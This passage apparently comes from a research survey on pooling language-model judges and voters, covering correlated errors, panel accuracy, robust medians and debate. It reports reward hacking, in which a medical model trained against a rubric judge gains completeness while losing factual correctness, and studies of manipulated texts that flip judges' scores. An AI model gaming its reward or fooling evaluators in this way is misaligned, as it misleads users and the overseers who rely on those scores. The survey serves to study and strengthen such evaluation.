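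The separate panel was useful for deciding when to stop training. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Developers who use their whole panel as the reward lose this check, because they have no outside score to compare the reward with.

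Even a panel that applies the rubric well can favour worse answers. After the medical model was trained with the stronger judge, the three panel members preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

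The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Longer answers with more claims could therefore score better even as the number of false claims rose. Adding more judges cannot correct this if they all use the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found the problem only by asking the same three models to judge without the rubric.

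Their evidence on the cause is correlational, since they did not change the rubrics and retrain. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for more controlled tests, in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and watch how the model learns to exploit it during training. Planting the same bias in some or all members of a panel would show how many unbiased judges a pool needs.

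## Audits of language-model panels and votes

The strict judges in the trivia experiment came from five developers, but they rejected mostly the same correct answers. Audits measure how common such overlap is by asking many existing models the same questions and comparing their answers with a key.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so auditors can't tell which questions are out-of-distribution. Even an obscure question may have appeared in the training text along with its answer. Researchers therefore use inputs that are likely to be unfamiliar, such as questions about events after the training cutoff (the date the training text ends), strings of random characters, and questions from narrow specialist fields like the law of one country. But most audits use public test questions, many of them older than the models, so their results describe behavior on fairly familiar inputs.

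### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest audit, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | If models picked wrong options at random |
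|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Assuming that models pick wrong answers at random underestimates how often independent models will agree, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If three wrong options attract 60%, 25% and 15% of the models that err, two independent models that both err will choose the same option 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% under random picking. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than a link between the models. The cause hardly matters for a vote, since the tempting option gets the votes either way.

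When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than an average pair. This may be because strong models mainly miss questions that have a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Models with different brand names may also be the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

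*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its similarity measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer option. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Shared errors distort grades even if a judge has no preference for models like itself. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and grades answers by whether they match its own. A weaker model is right on 60%, all of them questions the judge also gets right, and on the 20% that both miss, it gives the judge's answer 60% of the time. The judge accepts 60% + 12% = 72% of its answers. A stronger model is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right. If it also matches the judge on 60% of the questions both miss, it scores 80% + 6% = 86%. Kim and colleagues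 found this pattern on both leaderboards, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A panel that sets the answer key by vote has the same bias on questions where most of its members make the same error.

The overlap also appears outside multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. These differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of that correlation may come from the human rater's own error, since the subtraction adds the same error to every model's difference.

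### What a unanimous panel is worth

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. In AlphaNLI they pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two chatbot answers. The first three datasets have 100 human labels per item. The last column estimates how a panel with the same error rates would perform if its members erred independently.

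| | Effective number of votes | Panel | Best judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 290 of these (90.9%). On the remaining items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but 9% of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. The judges tended to label items as contradictions when people did not, which accounted for half of the errors on items that all nine got wrong.

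Models may share errors because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli controlled for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed, but this disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. An item that is easy for people can still be hard for every model, so the test doesn't separate flaws the models share from difficulty specific to models.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Judges from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, and judges from different families 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Dropping Gemini from the nine-judge panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average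 correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three leading language models a set of answers that Jev, a specialised model for grading against a rubric, had graded confidently but wrongly. The median of the three models' grades repeated Jev's error in 82 of 83 cases. Some of the labels may be wrong when so many judges contradict them, but the panel added little as a check on Jev. Across seven sets of graded answers, no median of several judges was detectably better than the best single judge.

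### Questions that every model fails

Chen measured the co-failure rate, which limits the accuracy of every rule that selects one of the members' answers. The tests used up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Answer format | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Written result | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
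| Competitive programming | Program run on tests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, subset | Written answer | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

On MATH-500, the bell-curve model from the theory of pooling predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1% for all 67 language models, based on their average pairwise correlation. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times). Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two language models but fell further short as the pool grew.

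The formula requires the correlation between the models' hidden scores (0.78), which reflect how close each model came to the right answer. Right-or-wrong marks omit that information, so their correlation is lower (0.53). Using it instead, an easy mistake, would make the underestimate look 32-fold. Even the correct factor is based on only 17 questions.

Turkmen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a bell-curve model fitted to 12 language models on true-or-false medical questions closely reproduced how often several of them failed at once. The two results are compatible because Chen found the largest errors in large pools and on questions without answer options.

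Chen asked 79 of the science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on ten questions, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing explains much of this difference, since 20 models that each pick one of four options at random will all miss only 0.3% of the time. A lucky guess makes the pool appear to contain the answer, but no rule for choosing an answer can distinguish that guess from the others. Multiple-choice tests therefore hide shared ignorance that would show up in open-ended use. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so some of the ten failures could be grading errors.

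### Repeated samples from one model

A pool's members are most similar when they are copies of one model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sampled each of its models three times per item. The typical correlation between the hidden scores of two samples was 1.00, and taking the majority vote of the three samples lowered the average loss by only 0.001.

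*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured the correlation between panel members' right-or-wrong marks on mathematics and science questions. It was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one answer each from three different models beat three samples from one model by 16.7 percentage points at equal average accuracy, or about five of the 30 problems. But agreement among the different models was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right than agreement among samples from one model.

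In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 25 samples per question from each of five open-weight models. They used 100 questions each on facts, common sense and future events, and 35 from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert questions. All had two possible answers. The table gives the average sample's accuracy, then the majority vote's.

| Model | Facts | Expert questions | Common sense | Future events |
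|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1%, 61.0% | 27.3%, 28.7% | not reported | 52.6%, 53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0%, 79.9% | 10.1%, 11.7% | 62.5%, 38.9% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1%, 80.0% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 65.0%, 41.2% | 49.3%, 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8%, 77.0% | 28.2%, 25.1% | 51.7%, 28.3% | 49.8%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9%, 69.9% | 21.4%, 20.2% | 75.6%, 77.1% | 51.8%, 52.1% |

Four other rules did no better overall: taking the most confident sample, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting them by predicted popularity, and choosing the surprisingly popular answer. None was consistently more accurate than a single sample, even with all five models pooled. With so few questions, the votes' accuracies are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

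*Humanity's Last Exam* kept mainly questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which helps explain how models can score far below 50% on its yes-or-no questions. The three drops of more than 20 points on common-sense questions are harder to explain. Voting can lower scores that much only if the samples are closely split on many questions, in which case the most common answer should often change from one batch to the next. But changing the randomness setting changed the most common answer on only 1.5% of these questions. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain part of the drops.

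Repeated sampling helps on some tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that voting over samples raised the accuracy of small models from 74.2% to 80.8% on grade-school mathematics and from 61.6% to 68.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Their models reasoned before answering. Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose models had to answer first, found almost no gain on the same mathematics problems. Reasoning allows samples to make mistakes at different steps, and when the answer is a number, those mistakes can lead to many different wrong answers.

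Wrong answers were more concentrated on some benchmarks than on others. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and looked at problems on which the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems, it made up 20% to 63%.

### Inputs the models cannot have learned

The questions about future events concern outcomes after the models' training cutoffs. Every pooling rule scored close to 50% on them, and single samples were also right about half the time, which shows that the models had almost no knowledge of these outcomes to pool. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take the result as their clearest evidence against pooling, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vote among models that were guessing would score about 50% whether or not their errors were correlated.

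In another test, researchers gave models 10,000 meaningless strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected from each model's letter preferences, and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs scored clearly above 0, and the highest reached 0.35. No shared fact could have produced this agreement. The models in a panel can therefore favor the same answer even when the input contains no information, and a user who saw only the votes might mistake their agreement for evidence.

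*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas models with independent errors would have reached 64.9%. Working backwards from the second figure gives an average accuracy of about 60% for a single model, so voting did not improve accuracy.

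Law students and legal staff wrote new questions for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), and experts reviewed them. The exact questions could not have been in older models' training data, though the laws may have been. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
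| Majority vote of 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If models with these accuracies erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule that works without labels can recover the knowledge spread across the pool, but they tested only plain voting.

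One of the hardest questions concerned a 2024 constitutional ruling that the paper places after the models' training cutoffs, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Two others referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Models also missed questions whose right answer was "none" or "both" because they preferred a concrete option. Access to the legal texts would supply the missing ruling and resolution, but adding more models to the pool would not.

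### The choice of comparison

The Colombian vote was almost 10 points more accurate than the average model but 6 points less accurate than the best, and four of the 15 models were more accurate than the vote. It therefore looks like a success when compared with the average model and a failure when compared with the best. Much of the apparent conflict between audits comes from this choice of comparison.

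Much of the early enthusiasm for panels came from Verga and colleagues, whose panel of three small models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets at less than a seventh of the cost. The large judge was GPT-4, which was not on the panel, although Kohli describes the result as a comparison with the average judge. In 2024, the result was a good reason to replace one expensive judge with three cheap ones.

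Later audits compared panels with their own best member and found small or negative gains:

- *From Small to Large* (2026) pooled 12 models on medical questions. The vote scored 88.0% and the best model 88.3%, and the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best of all possible committees, with four members, reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost.
- *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, and the best single judge 89.55%. Having judges debate made the verdicts worse.
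- Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On average, a trio's vote was 2 points less accurate than its best member on a mix of easier tests, and 10 points less accurate on a harder one.

Picking the best of 495 possible four-member committees after seeing the results inflates the measured gain, so someone choosing a committee in advance should expect less than the 1.1 points gained on the medical questions.

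### Panels that do beat their best member

Pools do better when their members are about equally good. Using six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, Chen compared votes of three different models with votes of three samples from the best one. The different models scored 2.7 points higher on average and did better in all 60 random divisions of the data. Their error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance. Unequal skill explains why diversity appears not to help in many other audits, since the models that err differently from the best one are often worse.

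Ai and colleagues also chose similar members, namely GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Their rules estimate each model's accuracy without labels, using the pattern of agreement across many questions, and weight the votes accordingly.

| Task | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
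| Which mothers will leave a phone health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Ai and colleagues say the models had never seen the data on mothers, which came from the nonprofit ARMMAN. The weighted rule's small advantage on these data suggests that such weights can work on new material if the pool answers enough of it to re-estimate the pattern of agreement. Ai and colleagues also isolated the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The vote was right on 17.2% of those questions and the weighted rule on 24.8%, so weighting corrected some shared errors but left most of them in place.

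Kohli and Ai and colleagues nearly agree on the absolute gains from such rules, although Kohli's finding that they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one sounds much harsher. That 11% is a gain of 0.8 points over a plain vote, from the Dawid-Skene method on AlphaNLI, while Ai and colleagues gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points in the table above. Their gains were larger, up to 14 points, in pools that included weak models, where a plain vote leaves more room for improvement.

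Turkmen and colleagues changed the panel's members instead of the weights. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. Measuring this requires labelled items. On the medical questions, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their pooled error rate was 16.3%. Choosing the most accurate models instead produced a panel dominated by OpenAI models, with an error rate of 17.0%.

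A rule that mainly avoided overlap did worse because it soon added models with accuracies of 66% and 67%. The five models chosen by the better method had an error rate about half a percentage point below that of GPT-5-chat alone, which was 16.9% in the run for which the paper lists individual scores. Larger pools did worse because the method looks up how often each combination of answers was right in the labelled data, and 12 models can produce 4,096 combinations, most of them too rare to estimate.

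### Combining probabilities instead of answers

A vote discards how strongly each model favoured its answer. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead combine the probabilities that two models give to a whole text. They compare the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, rescaling each so that the probabilities of all texts add up to one.

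In the first case, two models each assign the right answer a probability of 50%. One assigns 40% to wrong answer X and 10% to wrong answer Y, and the other does the reverse. In the second case, both models assign 40% to the right answer and 60% to X. The table shows the pooled probability of the right answer in each case.

| | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models favour different wrong answers | 50% | 56% | 71% |
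| Models favour the same wrong answer | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The average can never beat the better model on this measure, because the probability it gives to right answers is the average of the models' probabilities. The product and the minimum can beat it, because they remove probability from answers that only one model favours, but they don't correct errors that the models share.

Applying these rules one word at a time can favour poor continuations. Chan and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of continuations to "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying word by word favoured "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of complete continuations favoured "Carl Sagan", who fits both descriptions. Their method therefore keeps ten partial texts, extends each step by step, and regularly replaces the unpromising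 ones with copies of the better ones. To combine models that split words differently, it works byte by byte.

In tests with Llama, Qwen and Phi models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the product and minimum beat the better member on most tasks, including database queries and grade-school mathematics, but not on MMLU. The tasks were standard ones, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The score was the chance that a randomly drawn output is right. In the first row of the table, the most probable answer is already right under all three rules, so the gain may be smaller for users who simply take that answer.

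### Remedies the audits support

Some model usually answers correctly, so perfectly routing each question to the most suitable model would have raised accuracy on Chen's mix of easier tests from 92.3% to 96.7%. The four routers tested achieved almost none of this gain. The best, which classified questions by their wording, scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and one of the others scored well below that model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same one. The wording of a question is evidently a poor guide to which strong model will fail on it.

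Pooling models is more useful when their answers can be checked. If tests can show whether a program works, a user can run the programs from every model and keep one that passes. In Chen's programming test, this could raise accuracy from 82.5% for the best model to as much as 92.1%. According to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, too, extra samples are valuable as candidates for a reliable check but much less valuable as votes.

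When no exact check exists, comparing the models' arguments can recover some right answers that a vote would discard. Yang and colleagues' method splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where the models diverge. An auditor model then reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, and decides which branch the evidence supports. Across four systems and four tests, this method beat majority voting by about 3.2 points. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it found the right answer on 65% of grade-school mathematics problems and 82% of competition problems.

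A judge that read the complete answers did no better than the vote, so the narrower comparison seems to matter. But Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known solutions, and all the models were small. The audits don't show how well an auditor would do on subjects where it lacks such training.

Agreement among samples can also save money. Chen had the cheap GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers differed too much. On held-out questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than choosing between the two models at random on the same budget. The method does not improve on the accuracy of Opus alone, and it does not pass on questions where all five samples share an error.

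When a panel of models grades open-ended work, the most useful addition is a set of human grades. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade diagnoses by ten models, which required more than 10,000 grades. The jury's scores generally agreed well with 300 scores from expert panels but were consistently stricter, so the researchers calibrated them to match. The three judges agreed so closely that the median of their scores had no clear advantage over the mean, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the strictness. As with the method of Shen and colleagues, a new type of case would need new human grades.

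## Stress tests with faulty raters and hostile inputs

To stress-test a pool, researchers replace some members' outputs with bad ones or write inputs meant to mislead the members, then measure how much the pooled result changes.

### The breakdown point

Suppose five judges grade an answer from 0 to 5. Four of them give it 4, 4, 5 and 4, and the software records a 0 for the fifth because it could not read that judge's output. The table shows how three pooling rules behave as more judges fail. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

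| Failed judges | Recorded scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 5, 0, 0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted members that can move the result arbitrarily far. It is one in five for the mean of five scores and three in five for the median. For a median of N scores, it is N/2, rounded up, divided by N, so it approaches one half in large panels. With the median, a panel of four withstands one faulty member, the same number as a panel of three. No rule that uses only the scores can withstand a faulty majority, because the faulty members could imitate sound ones.

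On a scale from 0 to 5, failed judges can't move the pooled score arbitrarily far, and one failed judge can shift the mean of five scores by at most a point. The useful figure on such a scale is the number of failures at which the faulty judges start to determine the result. The median can still be off below that number. If the sound judges give 3, 4 and 5 and two others fail with a 0, the median is 3, while the median of the sound judges alone is 4.

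A trimmed mean can be as robust as a median, but the user has to choose how much to trim. Acharya and colleagues point out that trimming too little leaves bad scores in the average, while trimming too much removes good ones. The right amount depends on the failure rate, which users seldom know.

### Scores on several attributes

Judges often rate an answer on several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity. Taking the median of each attribute separately can miss a faulty judge. In the following invented example, the answer's true score is 3 for both accuracy and clarity. A strict, a moderate and a lenient judge each give it the same score on both attributes, while a faulty judge gives it two different scores.

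| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate judge | 3 | 3 |
| Lenient judge | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty judge | 1 | 5 |
| *Mean* | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| *Median of each attribute* | 2 | 4 |
| *Geometric median* | 3 | 3 |

Each of the faulty judge's scores looks normal on its own because a sound judge gave the same score, but the combination is odd. The separate medians do worse than the mean here.

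The geometric median treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. In effect, every judge pulls the result towards its own point with the same force, however far away it is. At the moderate judge's point, (3, 3), the pulls of the strict and lenient judges cancel, and the faulty judge's pull alone is not enough to move the result. For a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

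A short procedure finds the geometric median, which has no direct formula. It starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by that judge's distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeats. In the example, the first round gives the moderate judge 55% of the weight and the faulty judge 18%, and moves the estimate from (2.5, 3.5) to about (2.6, 3.4).

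Acharya and colleagues build on a theorem about the geometric median. If the scores of three of five judges lie within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median of all five lies within 1.34r of the true scores, wherever the other two judges' scores are. If four of the five are within r, the bound is 1.03r. The theorem does not require independent judges, but an error that all the judges share increases r, and no median can remove that error.

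### Corrupting the scores of real judges

Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median on scores from 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The models scored answers from HelpSteer 2, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 3. Human annotators had rated the HelpSteer 2 answers on five attributes, and GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback answers on four. HelpSteer 3 had one score per item, based on human preferences. The researchers formed four committees of three models and randomly replaced up to 50% of individual scores. The table shows the root-mean-square error against the reference scores.

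| Replacement | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| None | best or nearly so | 0.01% to 6.4% larger error |
| All zeros, or the mirror image of the true scores | within 0.3 points of the geometric median | within 0.3 points of the mean |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score (HelpSteer 2, rate of 30%) | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Values far off the scale (HelpSteer 2, rate of 40%) | about 4,951 | about 9.2 |
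| True scores plus moderate random noise | slightly better | slightly worse |

The gain of about 19% with random extremes is the most informative result because both rules used the same three judges and the scores stayed within the scale. The ordinary median of each attribute did worse than the geometric median with random extremes and about equally well elsewhere.

The large gain in the off-scale case matters less than its size suggests. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so an estimate that is off by 9.2 is useless too, and software that rejects scores outside the scale would prevent both errors. The geometric median fails here because a 40% corruption rate affects at least two of the three judges on 35% of items.

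Acharya and colleagues used random noise as a control to test whether the robust rule helps when judges are merely imprecise, and found that it does not. All the rules improved as noisy scores replaced the judges' own, presumably because a true score with some noise is closer to the truth than the scores these judges usually gave.

They also report that a committee with 38 billion parameters in total beat the largest single judge, with an error of 1.18 compared with 1.55. But the single judge's scores had the same 30% corruption, and there were no other judges to outvote a bad score. The comparison shows the value of having a second and third judge, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

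### Failures that coincide

The case for a median depends on failures staying in the minority, which is likely when output is only occasionally unreadable. Unreadable output was rare on average in all three collections, and the smallest judge's 33% rate on multilingual prompts seems to come from only 100 prompts. Most of the corruption rates in the experiment are therefore much higher than the rate of unreadable output a user would see.

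A judge can also fail by giving a readable score that is badly wrong, and judges tend to fail this way on the same answers. Acharya and colleagues recorded which judges came within a set distance of the reference scores on each answer. These outcomes had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between pairs of judges, which makes three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Their experiment corrupted each score independently, so it did not test correlated failures. Suppose each of three judges fails on 10% of answers. Faulty judges can control the median when at least two fail on the same answer, which happens on 2.8% of answers if failures are independent. If failures have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of judges, it happens on 5.5% to 14.5% of answers, depending on how often all three fail at once.

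Acharya and colleagues extend their guarantee to correlated judges, but it holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²n), where n is the effective number of judges and β must be below one half. For the committees they tested, n was 1.5, which makes this bound negative for every allowed β, so it guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. The theory also assumes that a sound judge's errors average out to zero, but on UltraFeedback the Claude judges scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low on average, and several small models scored it too high by about as much. The median score from a panel of those small models would be too high even if none of them malfunctioned.

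### A medical panel that takes the median

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, used the median score from five language models to screen medical answers for harm. Ministral-14B answered questions from three collections of medical questions. Five models, including Ministral, scored 2,849 of its answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. The system flagged an answer as critical if the median for any kind of harm reached 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of the answers to questions about patient cases and 2.9% of those to questions about research abstracts.

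The jurors' scores differed a great deal. Gemma's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and a Qwen model trained for programming scored false information at 0.4 times the average. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the median of the five scores because it keeps one or two such jurors from deciding a verdict.

Taking the median can also hide a correct warning from a single juror. If four jurors give 0.1 or 0.2 and the fifth gives 0.9 because it alone has noticed a dangerous dose, the median is at most 0.2. Nemotron scored privacy harm at 2.3 times the panel's average, but privacy triggered only one critical verdict among all 2,849 answers. Without labels from physicians, nobody can tell whether Nemotron was oversensitive or the other four missed the problem. For screening, it would be safer to send answers with one very high score to a person than to rely on the median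 alone.

When a juror's score was unreadable, the software prompted it again for a simpler rating, and finally for "low", "medium" or "high". "High" counted as exactly 0.4, so three such replies were enough to flag an answer. An unrecognisable reply counted as 0.1, which meant little harm. Retries supplied 2.2% of all scores.

### Manipulated texts

A faulty judge makes errors regardless of what it reads, while a hostile text is written to make sound judges err, for instance by giving a poor answer a high grade. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how often manipulated texts changed a judge's score by at least two points or reversed its preference between two answers. The figures are for an attack that adapts to the judge, and most have a margin of error of six to seven points.

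| Judge | Manipulation succeeds |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports that committees of five to seven judges lower the attack success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the reduction is 16 to 24 points, and a committee of three is not detectably better than Claude alone. The larger committees resisted manipulation better than any single judge tested, but required five to seven times as much computation. All five judges are old models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

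The thesis proves that when a pool averages its members' probabilities, changing the input changes the pool's output by no more than the average change among its members. Suppose a manipulated text raises one judge's probability of a "good" verdict from 20% to 90% and another's from 20% to 30%. The pool's probability rises from 20% to 60%, a change of 40 points, which is the average of the judges' 70 and 10. The pool is therefore no easier to manipulate than its average member, but it can be much easier to manipulate than its most robust one.

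Maloyan's committees voted, so the theorem does not cover them. A text that reverses two of three verdicts moves the average member by only two thirds but fully reverses the committee's decision. Condorcet's theorem does not explain the results either. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 resisted manipulation slightly more than half the time, but the open models resisted less than half the time. If the five judges in the table voted independently and resisted at those rates, manipulation would succeed about 66% of the time rather than the reported 27%.

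The result is probably better because a text adapted to one judge works less well on others. Maloyan found that 50.5% to 62.6% of manipulations carried over from one open model to another. The next table shows how much this share matters. It assumes that a text is certain to fool one member and fools each of the others independently with the given probability.

| Committee | Carries over 20% of the time | Carries over 60% of the time | Measured success |
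|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 36% | 84% | 39.4% |
| Five members | 18% | 82% | 26.8% |
| Seven members | 10% | 82% | 19.3% |

Adding members to a committee helps only if most of them resist an attack text written for another model. The measured attack success rates fall steadily as committees grow, which suggests that the texts carried over to other members less than half the time. Maloyan's committees mixed model families, and preliminary tests with single-family committees showed much smaller gains.

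Maloyan measured how well manipulations carry over from one model to another but did not test why they do, so the cause remains unknown. Similar training text is a plausible cause. Models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, and something that leads two models to the same mistake on unmanipulated inputs may also make them vulnerable to the same manipulation. A harder test would adapt the manipulation to the whole committee, since an attacker who can see the pooled verdict doesn't have to target a single member.

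### When models read each other's answers

When members of a pool vote separately, a faulty member affects only its own vote. The majority of five independent members, each 80% accurate, is right 94% of the time. That falls to 82% if one of them always gives the wrong answer, and to 51% if two do. In a debate, models read each other's answers and may revise their own before the final decision, so a faulty model can also change the others' answers.

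*Debate or Vote* (2025) compares debate with voting in theory, treating each round of debate as an update in which a model adds the answers it reads to the evidence it already holds. If every model starts with a 60% chance of the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, so its average chance stays at 60%. Debate therefore brings the models closer to agreement without making them more accurate on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority vote, provided that at least one model starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth and some further conditions hold.

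In the updating model, a participant that keeps repeating a wrong answer makes the honest models less likely to be right. Suppose two honest models each start with evidence worth three right answers and two wrong ones, and a third participant gives the same wrong answer in every round. An honest model's average chance of being right falls from 60% to 51% after one round and to 46% after two.

Real models update less mechanically. In logical-reasoning tasks, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models that began in a correct majority gave the right answer more than 97% of the time after debate. Pressure from a majority also made models less likely to correct mistakes on their own, so debate is most dangerous when there are many faulty participants or they sound alike.

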